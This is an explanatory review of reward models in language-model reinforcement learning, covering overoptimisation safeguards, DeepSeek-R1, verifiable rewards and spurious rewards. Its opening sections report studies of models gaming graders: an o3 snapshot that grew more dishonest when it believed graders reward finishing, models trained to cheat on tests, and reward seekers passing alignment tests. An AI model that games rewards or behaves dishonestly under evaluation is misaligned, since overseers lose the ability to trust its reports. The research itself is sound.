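| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
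|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any documents, so believing that graders reward finishing left it about as dishonest as before, while believing that they reward honesty made it much more honest. The early snapshot became more honest under both conditions, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to promises. In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, and the gap between the two conditions was again small for the early snapshot and large for the late one.

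To check that the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a different party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's gaps favoured the party it was trained to please. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had independently trained to cheat on tests. One, based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A weaker cheater based on Kimi K2.5 changed much less. Training a model to cheat in one way can therefore coincide with a broader focus on graders, but a model can also cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests.

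This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made one model more sensitive to what it believed graders want. But it comes from a single training run, and the honesty comparison uses only two snapshots. The models that people use also go through safety training, which might reduce the effect or might mostly teach a model that graders like good behaviour. The study doesn't show which. If safety training mostly teaches models what graders like, ordinary alignment tests would miss the problem, because a reward seeker has an incentive to do well on them.

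### Why training might favour reward seekers

Højmark and colleagues suggest that training favours reward seeking because pleasing the grader works in many environments. This effect could be strong. Suppose each successful use of a strategy multiplies its odds by 1.01, and a policy trains for 1,000 rounds. If all the rounds use the same task, a trick specific to that task and a general habit of working out what the grader wants both grow about 21,000-fold, so whichever was more common at the start stays more common. If the rounds are spread evenly over ten tasks, each specific trick is used in only 100 rounds and grows 2.7-fold, while the general habit is still used in all 1,000. The general habit can then end up more common than any of the tricks even if it started out thousands of times rarer.

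*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a toy mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning eventually dominates if training is varied enough, however unlikely that reasoning is at the start. The variety needed roughly follows a power law in the starting probability.

Toy models don't show which pressures matter in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for separating and measuring these pressures. A trait is any tendency that can become more or less common during training, such as reasoning about the grader. The researchers checked the framework on several training set-ups.

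The o3 results are consistent with the toy model's prediction about variety but don't test it, because they follow one run over time instead of comparing runs with more and less variety. That comparison would be worth making because developers usually add variety to stop a policy from relying on the quirks of a single task. If the prediction is right, doing so also makes the policy more likely to learn to rely on the grader.

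## Choosing a reward model and limiting its exploitation

Developers can train a reward model themselves or download a published one. They usually compare candidates by ranking accuracy, the share of test pairs in which a reward model gives the higher score to the reply that people chose. Ranking accuracy is easy to measure, but developers care about how good a policy becomes after training on the reward model, and measuring that takes a separate training run for each candidate. Reward models with similar ranking accuracy can produce policies of very different quality.

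### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

A test of ranking accuracy counts every pair of replies equally, whereas a policy in training only receives scores for the replies it writes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared five reward models for the same policy, a Pythia language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The reward models differed only in their training pairs. Some pairs were replies the policy wrote, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' replies. A gold reward model labelled all the pairs.

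| Share of prompts with the policy's own replies | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

Anyone choosing by the last column would pick the reward model that is worst at ranking the policy's own replies. Policies trained with reward models of that kind learned poorly and tended to hack the reward.

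A reward model that ranks the policy's own replies correctly can still train it slowly, because the speed of learning also depends on the gaps between scores. Suppose a policy produces two replies equally often. If they score 1 and 0, the better one is 0.5 above the policy's average. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, it is only 0.01 above, so the policy starts learning fifty times more slowly. Multiplying every score by 50 would fix this example, but it helps less if the reward model separates gibberish from ordinary replies by a wide margin and barely distinguishes the ordinary ones, since multiplying enlarges both gaps.

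Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to v^(−1/3), where v is the variance of the scores across the policy's replies to the same prompt. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

To test this, they compressed the gold model's scores without changing their order. This produced a reward model with perfect accuracy but little variance, and policies trained on it improved much more slowly than those trained on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. In longer runs, the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse.

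After one pass, the gain in gold reward correlated 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's replies. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy hurts, because the researchers tested only a handful of reward models and deliberately made one of them perfectly accurate but bad at separating replies. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

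The problem may be milder with GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that divides each score by the spread of scores among replies to the same prompt. This enlarges small differences between scores, but it also magnifies any noise in them.

Because variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, no single reward model is best for training every policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with the same four public reward models, the best reward model differed between language models. Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

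Shang and colleagues tried to fix the accuracy test. Their version doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if the rejected replies score below the policy's average, since such errors are mostly harmless in their theory. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The revised measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to replies that the policy was unlikely to write did not consistently help, so errors on rare replies are probably not the main reason accuracy predicts the results poorly.

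### What benchmark scores predict

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of the link between benchmark scores and results. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts on six subjects, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, a reward model has to score one correct reply above three incorrect ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

The benchmark predicted best-of-n performance well. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 replies to prompts from seven other tests, the average quality of their picks had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores.

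They then used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Very low benchmark scores went with worse policies, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 mostly raised the policy's average on nine tasks by about the same amount, from 54 to around 60.

Some top-scoring reward models started from a different fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 than the policy did. Training with them often failed to improve the policy, even though both versions came from the same original model. Results also fell when a reward model had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and train their own from the same starting model as their policy, instead of downloading the finished one.

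Training can succeed with one reward model and fail with another that has similar benchmark scores. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two language models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, as judges that write an assessment of two replies and then name the better one. Their scores were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. The researchers used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the training reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests of reasoning, coding and conversation, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

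In a third comparison, from Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* report, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) fitted reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to preference data and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The smallest reward model scored 92 on the original RewardBench and the largest scored 95. The policy raised its reward by writing longer answers when trained with the smallest, but the length of its answers stayed much more stable with the largest.

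The difference also showed on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares replies. The score of the policy trained with the 7B reward model dropped substantially once the researchers adjusted for style, which means that much of its apparent improvement came from length and presentation. The policy trained with the 72B model did best after the adjustment and scored about 3 points higher on a mathematics competition.

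Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter models still got about 21 points worse at following exact instructions, such as limits on length, after training with the larger reward model. The researchers partly blame the reward model for encouraging qualities that people like but that conflict with strict constraints. A later round of training, using a program that checks the constraints, more than made up the loss.

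### What each safeguard can fix

Developers can't tell in advance exactly how a reward model will fail, so they also use safeguards during training. These address different errors in the chain from what people want to the fitted score:

| Safeguard | Error it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stopping | Fitting errors on unfamiliar outputs, by keeping the policy away from them | Loses improvements that lie further away |
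| Ensembles and pessimistic scores | Fitting errors that differ between networks | More computing, and less reward for good but unusual replies |
| Fresh comparisons | Sampling errors, by covering what the policy now writes | Human labour in every round |
| Length and style correction | Haste errors that come from a known habit of raters | Less reward for replies that are long for a good reason |
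| Reasoning before the verdict | Fitting errors that come from superficial features | More computing, and reference explanations if developers train the reasoning |

These safeguards don't correct raters' mistakes. If raters accept a wrong proof because they can't follow it, a larger or more cautious reward model will at best predict their mistake more reliably. The safeguards also don't resolve disagreement between people, since the policy still trains on one score per output.

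### Stopping earlier

Gao and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty increases the gold reward a policy earns at a given KL divergence from the initial policy. They trained policies with several penalty strengths and found no measurable difference. The penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, much like stopping training sooner.

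At the same divergence, the penalised policies did earn higher proxy rewards, so the gap between proxy and gold rewards was wider. The researchers therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments. They warned that the result might be sensitive to the training settings. PPO's limit on the size of each update seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though they couldn't explain why.

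If that result holds generally, a KL penalty is mainly a convenience. It can stop a policy before the peak without anyone watching for it, but developers still have to choose the right strength.

Nvidia's experiments suggest that such restraints matter mostly when the reward model is weak. With the 7B reward model, training stayed stable for only about 350 steps despite a small KL penalty. Two changes extended this to 950 steps:

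- The researchers averaged the training loss within each reply first, so that long replies no longer counted for more than short ones.
- They compressed the rewards for each prompt into the range from −1 to 1, so that one absurdly high score could not dominate an update.

The Arena-Hard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8. The style-adjusted score, however, rose from 43.1 to 46.6 with the first change and fell to 45.8 with the second, so the second change improved style more than substance. With the 72B reward model, Wang, Lee and colleagues got slightly better results without the penalty or either change than with them.

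They also used only prompts from the reward model's training data, because prompts unlike these often made training unstable. They left out mathematics prompts too, because including them had lowered the policy's score on a mathematics competition by 2%.

### Asking several reward models

Reward models trained from different random starting points can make different mistakes on unfamiliar outputs, so disagreement among them suggests a score may be wrong. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested three ways of combining the scores of five such models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

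Suppose the five models score reply A 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score reply B 2.5. Ranking by average score puts A first, by 3 to 2.5, because of one model's outlier. Ranking by lowest score puts B first, by 2.5 to 2. Subtracting half the variance from the average also puts B first, because the variance is 4 for A and 0 for B, which leaves A with 1 and B with 2.5.

The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in its main comparison, proxies with 44 million parameters. The researchers also reversed a quarter of the labels in another version to imitate disagreement among human raters. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, they saw no overoptimisation with the two pessimistic methods, but averaging still led to some when the labels were noisy. The final gold reward was up to 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to 75% higher with noisy labels.

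With PPO, the pessimistic methods reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably limited improvement.

Taking the lowest score works as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the output. If all five give a 7 to a reply with invented sources, the lowest score is 7 and the disagreement is zero. Such shared errors are likely, because all five networks in the experiment started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons. Only the initial values of the final layer and the order of the data differed. Adding more networks of this kind wouldn't help detect a mistake that comes from the data.

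A newer comparison is less favourable to ensembles. Wang, Liu and Blanchet trained a policy with half a billion parameters using various methods and recorded the highest gold reward each one reached, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Highest gold reward |
|---|---|
| Their regret-based method | 1.43 |
| GRPO with one reward model | 1.27 |
| PPO with one reward model | 1.20 |
| Ensemble, average minus disagreement | 1.00 |
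| Ensemble, average | 0.94 |
| Worst-case scoring | 0.79 |

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The ensemble paper mostly compared policies after a fixed amount of training, when training against a single reward model had already made the policy worse. Wang, Liu and Blanchet compared policies at their peak performance. An ensemble can prevent a late decline in performance without improving the best policy, so it is less useful to a developer who can find the peak by other means.

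They argue that worst-case scoring did poorly because it can ignore what the reward model got right. Suppose reply A scores 3 and reply B scores 2, but the scores may be off by a total of 4 points. Worst-case scoring assumes that the error falls on whichever reply the policy produces more often, so the safest policy produces each reply half the time, regardless of which scored higher.

The regret-based method minimises the most that the policy could fall short of the best alternative. Let p be the probability of A. If A is really worth 4 points more than its score, it beats B by 5 points and the shortfall is 5 × (1 − p). If B is really worth 4 points more than its score, it beats A by 3 points and the shortfall is 3p. The larger of the two shortfalls is smallest at p = 5/8, so the policy still favours A. In training, the method adds a bonus for replies that score highly but that the policy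 rarely produces. Adding this bonus takes very little extra computing.

The result is promising but comes from the method's inventors, who used small models and a gold model from the same family of networks as the proxy.

### Collecting new comparisons

Developers can ask people to compare the policy's latest outputs and then retrain the reward model on those comparisons, instead of restricting the policy. The Pong failure of 2017 showed what can happen without this step. The accuracy figures for Pythia also support retraining, since training a reward model on the policy's own replies made it better at ranking them.

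Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict how much repeated relabelling should help. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, one round of training has a gold reward of d(a − b·log d). Now divide the same distance into k rounds with a new reward model for each. Every round covers d/k and adds

(d/k) × (a − b·log(d/k))

Together, the k rounds give a gold reward of d(a − b·log d + b·log k), which is b·d·log k more than a single round over the same distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold reward from a single round peaks at 1.36, when d = 2.72. Covering that distance in two rounds adds 0.5 × 2.72 × log 2 = 0.94.

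The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. The first assumption is doubtful because it implies that every round has the same maximum gain, so ten rounds could gain ten times as much as one, or 13.6 standard deviations of the gold score in this example. Real policies would surely stop improving well before then.

Because the formula's slope is infinite at the start, it also predicts unlimited gains from dividing a fixed distance into ever smaller rounds. Gao and colleagues expected this prediction to fail beyond some number of rounds and left finding that number to future research.

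Keeping b constant probably also takes a similar amount of new data each round, so human labour would grow roughly in proportion to k, while the predicted gain at a fixed distance grows only with log k. The first few extra rounds therefore give the most gain for the labour. New comparisons don't reduce the loss that a represents, which includes selection for random errors in the scores. If the raters have a blind spot, it affects every round, and a policy that has learned to exploit it will show them more cases they misjudge.

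### Correcting for length and style

When developers know that raters favour longer replies, they can estimate the size of this preference and remove it from the reward model's scores. One way is to add the difference in length to the Bradley-Terry formula as a separate term when fitting the reward model, then leave that term out when scoring. Suppose 60% of raters choose reply A, which is 100 words longer than reply B. Without the length term, the fitted gap between their scores would be 0.41. If 100 extra words are worth 0.30 across the whole dataset, the gap shrinks to 0.11, which corresponds to 53% of raters choosing A.

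This is the only safeguard aimed at the raters' own errors, but it corrects an average habit, not individual mistakes. It subtracts the same 0.30 from a reply with 100 words of padding as from one with 100 words of necessary explanation. It also works only for habits that someone has noticed and can measure, and an undeserved air of authority is much harder to measure than length.

Developers can also choose training data in which the more polished reply is the worse one. Nvidia's researchers had a stronger language model answer a slightly altered prompt, which produced a polished reply that was off-topic for the original prompt. They paired it with a good reply from a weaker model and labelled the good reply as the winner. A reward model that relies on polish gets such pairs wrong, so training on them pushes it towards judging content. Asking the stronger model to write answers with subtle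 mistakes did not work.

The same team used written rules to penalize some flaws. If a policy mixed other languages into its answer to an English prompt, one rule gave the answer a score 10 below the lowest in the batch.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A reward model that outputs only a number doesn't show why one reply scored higher than another. A judge that writes out its reasoning makes some errors visible, and the extra computation may help the judge check claims instead of reacting to presentation. But the reasoning doesn't always lead to better policies, and in Raychev and colleagues' creative writing experiments it usually didn't.

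Lai and colleagues examined their two judges' reasoning to find out why the benchmarks had not shown the difference between them. They had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, compare each explanation with a reference explanation. A judge might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply contains a bulleted list. A policy trained with such a judge can learn to write lists. On the three benchmarks, Qwen3-14B gave an inadequate reason for 20% to 40% of its correct verdicts, and RRM-32B did so for 37% to 62%.

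Judges are usually trained with a reward for each correct verdict, but this can make their reasons worse. On one benchmark, this training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with inadequate reasons from 40% to 47%. Lai and colleagues instead rewarded a judge only if the verdict was correct and a second model found that the explanation matched the reference. This lowered the share to 29% and raised accuracy to 76.3%.

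They then used the judges to train an 8-billion-parameter policy, which started with an average score of 53.9 on eight tests:

| How the judge was trained | Policy's score with an 8B judge | Policy's score with a 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Rewarded for correct verdicts | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Rewarded for correct verdicts with matching reasons | 59.7 | 61.7 |

The gains were mostly in conversation, and the policy's results on a mathematics competition fell slightly even with the best judges. Across all the judges, the policy's final score had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the judge's accuracy, depending on the benchmark, but 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of verdicts that were correct for matching reasons. These figures come from a small number of judges, several of which Lai and colleagues had trained to do well on the second measure.

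The method also needs a strong model to write a reference explanation for every training pair, and another to check the judge's reasoning throughout training. There can be several good reasons to prefer the same reply, so a judge may lose its reward for giving a good reason that the reference leaves out. A sensible explanation also doesn't prove that the judge relied on it.

For most of the training data, Gemini 3 Pro was told which reply had won and asked to explain why. If the label was wrong, Gemini had to justify the wrong choice, and the judge was then rewarded for giving the same justification.

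## The case for rewards that can be checked

For some tasks, developers don't have to predict which output people would prefer, because a program can check the output directly. Such a program is a verifier, and the reward it gives is a verifiable reward, usually 1 for an output that passes and 0 for one that fails. There are three main kinds of check:

- An answer checker extracts the final answer from a reply and compares it with an answer key.
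- A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones.
- A proof checker such as Lean reads a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules.

An answer that matches the reference doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it is sound, and a test suite covers only the inputs it tries. A proof checker covers every step. But as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, it certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and someone still has to check that this statement expresses the intended problem.

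*Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for turning a pretrained language model into an assistant, introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The researchers first trained the model on example replies and preference comparisons, then ran PPO with a verifier in place of the reward model. Half of the 29,946 prompts were maths problems with known answers, and the rest were instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on length. A correct reply earned 10 points and any other reply earned 0, with the usual KL penalty.

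The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on grade-school maths problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on harder ones. Its average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. Weakening the KL penalty typically lowered the average. A check on maths answers therefore doesn't protect the model's other abilities.

### The argument

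The case for checks rests on three premises:

1. A policy that trains long enough against a learned reward model will exploit it.
2. Language models need long training to become good at reasoning.
3. Some reasoning tasks have checks that are cheap and exact.

If all three hold, developers should use the check as the reward on those tasks. The best-known attempt is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek.

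### Training on checks alone

Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, using only reinforcement learning. They used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training. Retraining such a model would also have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process.

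The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward checked the final answer to a maths problem or ran a program against tests. The format reward checked that the model had put its reasoning between designated tags, but neither part assessed the quality of the reasoning.

At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps it wrote 5.3 million answers, about five times as many as in OpenAI's summarisation work, and each could run to tens of thousands of words. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It jumped around step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer. The model also began to check and revise its work, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

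These results support the premise that reasoning needs long training, but a smaller model can skip that training by imitating the outputs of a stronger model that has already had it. Guo and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. Another model of the same size, trained to imitate 800,000 examples produced mostly with DeepSeek's larger models, reached 72.6%.

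### How a group of answers becomes an update

DeepSeek used GRPO, which compares answers to the same question with one another. Each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If 2 of 8 answers pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A passing answer then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and a failing one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

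| Answers that pass, out of 8 | Advantage if it passes | Advantage if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | none | none |

A rare success is strongly reinforced. But if all answers in a group pass or all fail, every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, only 15% of groups of 16 answers will contain at least one correct answer. At a success rate of 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups will.

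A model therefore learns least from the hardest problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training needs outside structure, such as a curriculum, before a model can learn anything from the reward on these problems.

### Bringing preferences back

DeepSeek-R1-Zero reasoned well, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it followed instructions poorly. To make DeepSeek-R1, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning with rewards that could be checked, including one for keeping to a single language. They fine-tuned again on 800,000 examples, which included writing and factual questions, and finished with a second stage of reinforcement learning.

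In this last stage, checks scored the reasoning tasks and reward models scored general requests. The reward model for helpfulness was trained on 66,000 pairs of replies compared by DeepSeek-V3 rather than by people. The stage lasted 1,700 steps, but the researchers used preference rewards only in the last 400, because they found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. Their supplementary material plots a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell.

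That run is weaker evidence for the premise about exploitation than it may seem. Programming got worse during training on a reward for helpfulness, but the run didn't test a reward model trained to recognise correct programs. The policy may also have lost skills that didn't affect the reward, without exploiting any error. The experiments with gold reward models show exploitation more directly, though they also suggest that larger reward models and fresh comparisons can delay it. The premise is best read as saying that developers can keep a reward model useful for longer, but only if they keep spending money on it.

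Guo and colleagues also found that a language model worked well as a grader when it compared short answers with a known correct one. Having a reference answer may therefore matter more than whether the grader is a neural network.

A limited amount of preference training did no visible harm to reasoning:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the last stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
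| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests judged by a language model | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

The last column reflects all 1,700 steps, so the table can't show how much of the change came from the preference rewards. AlpacaEval is itself a proxy for what users want.

### How cheap and exact the checks are

DeepSeek's reasoning prompts included 26,000 maths problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems and a set of programming tasks. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether an ordinary written proof is correct. They also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long.

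A check that is easy to run can still take a lot of work to build. Researchers had a language model write programs that generated test inputs for over 7,600 contest problems whose original tests were not public. They threw out tests that correct solutions failed, then kept those that exposed wrong solutions.

The checks are also not entirely exact. A guess on a multiple-choice question with four to eight options passes 12.5% to 25% of the time. Answer checkers reject some correct answers, and test suites accept some wrong programs. The premise therefore holds for many maths and programming problems, but only approximately.

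### Which errors a check removes

In the chain from what people want to a reward model's score, a check removes some errors completely and leaves others:

| Error | With a programmatic check |
|---|---|
| Haste | Gone, since the program applies the same rule to every output |
| Pooling | Gone where everyone accepts the same answer as correct |
| Fitting | Gone, since no network has to generalise from examples |
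| Sampling | Smaller, since the program scores every new output, but someone still chooses the questions |
| Blind spot | Still possible, since whoever writes the check can leave out part of what they want |

Having no fitting errors matters most in long training. An answer key applies equally well to unfamiliar outputs, where a reward model has to extrapolate. Developers can therefore let the policy move much further from its starting point. DeepSeek used a KL coefficient of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep the policy close to the original model.

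A reward that can be checked may still miss part of what developers want. An answer key works well for rewarding correct answers, but not for rewarding sound reasoning, because a lucky guess earns as much as a valid derivation. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether a second model could tell from the written reasoning alone which answer it led to. The paper concluded that rewarding the final answer does not ensure that the reasoning can be checked or that it influences the answer. This is a problem for oversight that relies on reading a model's reasoning.

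### New ability or better use of old ability

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

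The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

A two-problem example shows how this can happen. A base model solves each problem on 2% of attempts, and after training it solves one on 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 50%.

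Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved and found valid reasoning for five out of six. The base model also assigned quite a high probability to the trained model's answers. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger one did widen the range of problems it could solve.

One objection is that this training was short. One of the programming models had trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for longer would surpass the base model.

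*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that RLVR improves simple sub-tasks and combines them into reasoning that the base model did not produce before. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves it 12% of the time. The solution is new for practical purposes, even though the base model could already do each step.

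In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the token choices (words or pieces of words) that account for the gain from RLVR. Their training had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the answers but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

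The result partly supports both sides. The base model can write most of a good solution but needs help at a few points, and making it favour its own most likely outputs did not consistently improve its AIME scores. RLVR probably builds mostly on abilities from pretraining, but the choices it adds can be hard to get any other way.

### Gains from meaningless rewards

A stranger finding makes improvements after RLVR harder to interpret. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. It started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

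| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The same spurious rewards did little for most Llama and OLMo models and made some of them worse.

A later version of the paper explains this partly by clipping, the limit that GRPO places on how far an update can change an output's probability. Shao and colleagues show that clipping can favour behaviour that was already common, even when the rewards contain no information. For example, Qwen already wrote out Python code while reasoning, without running it, in 65% of its answers, and this rose to over 90%.

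More frequent use of code can't explain the whole gain, however. Before training, the model was right on 60.9% of answers with code and 28.0% of those without. At those rates, using code every time would have raised accuracy to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points, but random rewards produced almost twice that gain.

Memorisation may account for some of the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen's pretraining data contained benchmark questions and that the test format probably made the model's starting accuracy look too low. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards push the model towards recalling stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that its own training data was contaminated, and finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are.

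Results on newer questions at least partly fit the memorisation account. On AIME 2025, which was released after the models' training data cutoff, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Random rewards can also work outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo model on meaningless strings of tokens with random rewards, and the outcome depended sharply on whether the strings came with a maths instruction. A Qwen model and a Llama model showed the same pattern. The paper suggests that a prompt can bring out behaviour the model already has, and that some random updates then make that behaviour more usable.

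A rise in benchmark scores is therefore poor evidence that a model learned from checked rewards, unless researchers also compare it with the rise from random rewards and test the model on questions written after its training. DeepSeek published no comparison with random rewards, but R1 solved 75% of AIME 2025, which took place after its training.

### Checks and preferences in current training

Developers of general assistants need both kinds of reward, because most requests have no answer key. The leading laboratories disclose little about how they combine them. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes models such as ChatGPT and Claude in 2026 as the products of many rounds of training, the full details of which are unpublished. Some developers also train specialised models separately and then merge them.

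Published recipes differ mainly in the order in which they use preferences and checks. Tülu 3 learned from preferences first and from checks afterwards, while DeepSeek-R1 began with checks and added preference rewards near the end. Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade, like Tülu 3, used a programmatic check after its preference training, which restored its ability to follow exact instructions.

All three recipes apply preference rewards and correctness checks to different prompts or in different stages, instead of adding them for the same reply. *Tulu 3* tested adding a reward model's scores to the check on maths problems and found the results noisier and generally worse than with the check alone.

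## How tests and answer checkers fail as rewards

A verifier can accept a wrong output, such as a faulty program that passes every test (a false positive), or reject a correct one, such as "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2" (a false negative). Both mistakes are common, but the harm they do in training depends more on whether the policy can learn to trigger them than on how often they occur.

### What error rates do to the learning signal

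The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects. Together they give

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

A right output gets an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong output gets an average reward equal to the false-positive rate, so J is the first average minus the second. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a coin toss, and negative when wrong outputs get more reward on average than right ones.

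A verifier with a fairly high J can still reward many wrong answers when the questions are hard. Suppose a policy gets 5% of its answers right, and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, so J is 0.7. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are right and 40 of those pass, while 95 of the 950 wrong answers also pass. Only 40 of the 135 rewarded answers, or about 30%, are right.

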